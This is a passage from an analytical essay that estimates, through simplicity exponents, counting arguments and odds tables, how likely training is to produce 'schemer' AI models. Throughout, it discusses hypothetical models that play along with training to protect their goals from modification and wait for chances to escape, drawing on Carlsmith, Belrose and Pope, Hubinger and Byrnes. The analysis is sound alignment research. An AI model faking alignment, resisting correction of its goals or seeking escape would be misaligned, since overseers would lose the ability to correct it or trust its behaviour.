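An exponent applies only to savings measured in the unit it was fitted to. For example, applying the seven-input network's raw Lempel-Ziv exponent, about 0.7, to a saving of 10 rescaled bits would give odds of about 130:1 instead of 1,000:1. If one unit of measure A equals r units of measure B, the exponent per unit of A is r times the exponent per unit of B. Nobody has measured r between pointer bits and any unit that has a fitted exponent, so the odds table gives only hypothetical values for a pointer saving.

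The table's figures also hold only if the two models differ in nothing but their goals. Carlsmith distinguishes three sorts of extra reasoning that a schemer has to do, one of which is deciding to play along with training. If this reasoning needs weights of its own, they reduce the schemer's advantage. At a million data points, an ordinary weight takes about ten bits off the schemer's prior probability, and a low exponent does not shrink that amount. Five such weights would cancel a 50-bit saving at a = 1, but at a = 0.3 the same saving is worth only 15 bits, and two weights would more than cancel it.

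Belrose and Pope suggest two further penalties on schemers. A schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that escape is now possible, which goes against neural networks' bias towards low-frequency functions. Belrose and Pope also describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower networks, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to build. Neither penalty has an estimate in bits.

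### Savings too small to settle the sign

Each goal's probability may also be below the simplicity-bias bound, typically by up to 3 to 7 bits in the circadian-clock map. If both probabilities are 0 to 7 bits below their bounds, the schemer's goal is certain to be more probable only when a × ΔK is above 7.

Training could shift the odds by up to another 6.6 bits, going by the frequent functions in the digit experiment. The table gives the saving below which we don't know whether the odds favour the schemer.

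| Exponent a | Goals up to 3 bits below the bound | Goals up to 7 bits below | Up to 7 bits below, plus training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 7 bits | 14 bits |
| 0.65 | 5 bits | 11 bits | 21 bits |
| 0.3 | 10 bits | 23 bits | 45 bits |
| 0.1 | 30 bits | 70 bits | 136 bits |

With a = 0.1 and a scatter of 7 bits, no saving within Carlsmith's limit is large enough to establish whether the odds favour a schemer. With a = 0.3 and the same scatter, a saving of 10 bits gives a central estimate of 8:1 in favour of a schemer, but the true odds could be anywhere from 1:16 to 1,000:1 before accounting for training error.

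Even when the bound doesn't settle which goal is more probable, the odds can favour one of them. Suppose each goal's probability falls below its bound by 0 to 7 bits, with every value equally likely and the two distances independent. In the example with 10 bits and a = 0.3, the schemer's goal is then more probable 84% of the time. Alaskandarani and Dingle's success rates on real maps were lower, at 63% to 82%, although their pairs differed in complexity by varying amounts.

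The unknown machine constants are a larger problem for savings in program length. The invariance theorem guarantees the sign of a saving only when the saving is thousands of bits, so it doesn't guarantee the sign of any saving in the odds table. Pointer length would avoid this problem only if we could measure it in the network's own code.

### From single goals to classes of goals

The shortest schemer goal is one of very many. Suppose that 2^K goals have pointers of K bits, for every K from 1 to 50, and that the same share of goals motivates scheming at every length. As in the complexity distribution for networks, the total probability of goals of length K is then proportional to 2^((1 − a)K). At a = 1, each length has 2% of the probability, so the ten shortest have a fifth of it. At a = 0.5, the total grows by 41% with each extra bit, so the longest 14 lengths have 99% of the probability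 and the ten shortest have about a millionth.

Suppose half the goals of each length motivate scheming, and only one goal, with a 10-bit pointer, works for a non-schemer. The shortest schemer goal has a 1-bit pointer. We can compare the non-schemer's goal with the shortest schemer goal alone or with all the schemer goals added together.

| Exponent a | Lengths with 99% of the probability | Shortest schemer goal against the non-schemer's | All schemer goals against the non-schemer's |
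|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 50 | 500:1 | 26,000:1 |
| 0.65 | longest 19 | 58:1 | 4 × 10^7:1 |
| 0.5 | longest 14 | 23:1 | 2 × 10^9:1 |
| 0.3 | longest 10 | 6.5:1 | 4 × 10^11:1 |
| 0.1 | longest 8 | 1.9:1 | 8 × 10^13:1 |

A low exponent therefore weakens the argument from the simplest goal but strengthens the argument from the number of goals. Showing that a is small does not show that schemers are improbable, because a small a also reduces the penalty on long goals, and in this example most of the long goals that would work are schemers' goals.

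The exponent does not affect the odds if non-schemer goals are also a constant share of the goals at every length. If half of all goals motivate scheming and one in a million works for a non-schemer, the odds are 500,000:1 in favour of schemers. The odds then depend only on the two shares, and nobody has measured either.

The count of 2^K assumes a particular code. In the standard code for whole numbers that puts a run of zeros in front of each number, the count of locations doubles only with every two extra bits. In this code, half of the probability falls on location 1 at a = 1, and the total probability is the same for every length at a = 0.5 instead of a = 1. So whether a given exponent is low enough for long goals to dominate depends on how fast the number of goals grows with length in the network's own code.

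### Whether counting goals is legitimate

At a = 0 all goals are equally probable, so only their number matters. This is the principle of indifference, which gives outcomes equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope argue that the principle is invalid and that most worry about scheming depends on it.

One objection to the principle of indifference is that its results change with how we divide up the outcomes. If we treat every orientation of a tumbling die as equally likely, we should expect dice to often come to rest on a corner, which almost never happens. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same objection with random chords, the lines that join two points on a circle. The probability that a random chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two end points at random,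 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

The odds of a schemer also depend on what is counted. Counting Carlsmith's four classes of model equally gives a schemer one chance in four. Counting 2^50 concepts equally, of which half motivate scheming and one works for a non-schemer, gives odds of about 6 × 10^14:1 in favour of a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts that ignorance justifies uncertainty about an AI's goals, but not a high probability of doom.

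Belrose and Pope also give an example where indifference leads to a false prediction, a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of them get all the training problems right, and nearly all of those are wrong almost everywhere else. Someone who applied indifference over functions would therefore predict that the network will fail on new problems, but the network generalises.

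The inequality that a network must satisfy to find a simple rule gives a condition on the exponent a in this example. The labelled share of the inputs is 992 in 100 million, so if the network could compute every one of these functions, a would have to be above 0.99999. In reality a network can compute only a tiny fraction of them, which relaxes the condition by an unknown amount. The example rules out a = 0 for the functions that a network computes. The result applies to goals only if goals behave like functions here, which is the main subject of the replies to Belrose and Pope.

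#### Hubinger's reply

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger objected that this is the wrong thing to count. He gave an example of a flawed argument about points that lie on a line. According to that argument, a learner should memorise the points, because there is only one way to implement the line but very many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. There are actually many ways to implement the line, because comments or other useless bits can be added to the shortest program for it.

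The useless bits can take any value, so the shorter program has far more versions, as in the earlier example of 1,000-bit strings. Counting programs therefore predicts generalisation, and it amounts to setting a = 1.

Hubinger does not claim to know the corresponding count for real networks. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* calls the inductive biases of machine learning "really confusing" and works through two plausible accounts of them separately. But he expects the bias towards simplicity to get stronger with scale, because a larger network can include algorithms that take more computation, so limits on computation matter less and simplicity matters more. His evidence is that larger networks generalise better. If he is right, the exponent for a future model would be closer to 1 than the exponent for a small one. However, the inference from better generalisation to a stronger simplicity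 bias assumes that a learner generalises exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior. The experiments with seven inputs showed only that a rate near one is needed when a network can compute every function.

#### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, regards the counting argument and the simplicity argument as two ways of making the same point. In terms of counting, the list that starts "the goal is aardvark, the goal is abacus" is much longer than the list that contains only "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits follow it become the goal.

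In his example, the eleven letters of "helpfulness" take about 52 bits, at about 4.7 bits per letter. There are also about 2^52 strings of eleven letters, so the saving in length and the count of alternatives are both 52 bits. They give the same odds only at a = 1. At a = 0.3, the saving changes the odds by only about 16 bits, while the number of alternatives is still 2^52. That number is an upper limit, because most strings of eleven letters name nothing.

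Another commenter doubted that counting goals adds anything once we weight them by simplicity. The commenter cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Randomising the coin's position in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted the randomised episodes, but they were more complicated than getting the coin.

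Byrnes answered that once a model can scheme, any goal fits the training data, because giving the right answers in training is the best way to achieve it. Game-playing AIs like this one are nowhere near capable of scheming. The experiment supports a strong weighting towards simple goals among goals that a few extra examples can distinguish. No training example could distinguish a perfect schemer from a non-schemer, so the result does not show which of the two a simplicity weighting would favour.

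#### Carlsmith's reply

Belrose and Pope report that Carlsmith, rather than relying on a strict count, finds a "hazy" version more compelling. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason against it. They answer that the many ways to overfit would once have seemed just as worrying. In the comments, they add that the more steps it takes to produce an AI's goals, the less reason there is to spread probability evenly over the results.

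Carlsmith replies in the comments with an analogy. Bob lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that he ate out on Saturday, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. We then learn that he spent an afternoon playing golf, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting failed for his afternoon, but that hardly changes the best guess about his dinner. Likewise, networks don't overfit, which shows that counting fails for functions, but we need a further reason to think that the bias that prevents overfitting also disfavours schemers.

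The analogy works only if Bob's tastes in leisure and in food are unrelated. Carlsmith considers that they may be related, and notes that the most obvious reason networks don't overfit is a bias towards simple functions. The worry is that this bias favours schemers. Evidence that networks don't overfit pushes the exponent a from 0 towards 1. That lowers the odds for the whole class in the example above from about 10^14:1 to 26,000:1, but raises the odds for the shortest schemer goal from about 2:1 to 500:1.

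#### The objection to goal slots

Belrose describes another part of the post as an argument in the alternative, for readers who still accept some form of the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer limits that principle to variables that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, one could spread probability evenly over goals without spreading it evenly over behaviours, and the parody about overfitting would no longer apply.

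Belrose and Pope reply that goals do not explain behaviour in this way. They think a trained model has many context-dependent habits, which people may or may not find it useful to sum up as a goal. Their example is a hospital planning system that asks a language model for N possible plans, scores each with a classifier trained to estimate the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The system contains a simple objective, but increasing N would lead it to plans that exploit the classifier's weaknesses, such as having staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, rather than to plans for blackmailing the hospital's administrators into cancelling surgery.

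If they are right, the pointer calculation fails before the exponent matters. A short objective inside a model would not determine how the model behaves outside its training situations, so the bits saved on that objective would not translate into odds of scheming. Commenters objected that people have goals that explain their behaviour, and that people do scheme. No value of a can settle this dispute, because it is about what future models will be like inside.

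### What strong selection for simplicity predicts

Carlsmith uses a hydrogen example to test simplicity arguments against the goals they predict. If the path of training doesn't matter, very strong selection for simple goals should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one that never came up in training.

If each extra bit halves a goal's probability (a = 1), the hydrogen prediction doesn't follow when there are 2^K goals at each length K up to 50 bits. Two goals then have one-bit pointers, and each has a probability of only 1%. That rises to about 15% at a = 1.5 and about 25% at a = 2. With this many short pointers, the prediction needs an exponent well above 1 or a training process that always converges on the single simplest solution. It would also follow at a = 1 if short pointers were scarce, as in the code that puts half of the probability on location 1.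 None of the fitted exponents reported for the maps and networks is above 1.

Carlsmith doubts the prediction, partly because it does not match the usual stories about schemers. He also points out that human goals relate to reproductive fitness in a way that is easy to understand, although the outcome of evolution may depend heavily on the path it took. He admits that he may be skeptical partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path of training.

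This is not good evidence for a low exponent, because a low exponent predicts something just as odd. At a = 1, half of the probability is on pointers longer than 25 bits, and at a = 0.5, half is on the two longest lengths. The model would then want a concept chosen almost at random from up to 10^15, and that concept would be no more related to gold coins than hydrogen is. So Carlsmith's doubt is not mainly about the value of a. If he is right that a schemer's goal would be related to its training, then either the network's code gives short pointers to concepts that were prominent in training, or the path of training matters more than length does.

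The first possibility would greatly reduce the saving. Carlsmith suggests that "threat" seems a simpler concept to people than "hydrogen" because threats mattered more to our ancestors. If 1,000 concepts are prominent, including the specified goal and reward on the episode, and a pointer to each takes at most 10 bits, the schemer can save at most 10 bits instead of 50. The 10-bit row of the odds table then gives the highest possible odds for its shortest goal.

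If the path matters more, no exponent converts bits into odds.

Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken a schemer's reason to play along, since training would keep simplifying its goal anyway. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's answer that such a model would reason about logical rather than physical causes. On this view, it should be the kind of model that plays along because there is some chance that training's biases favour it. Carlsmith replies that a model has no reason to think it has that chance if it can tell that its goal is not the simplest.

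The size of this problem depends on the rate, a. If training keeps drifting among goals in proportion to their prior probability, goals tend to get shorter only when a is above 1. At a = 1 all lengths are equally likely, and below 1 goals would tend to get longer. Any drift would still replace the goal that the schemer wanted to protect, so behaving well in training makes sense for it only if doing so also stops the drift.
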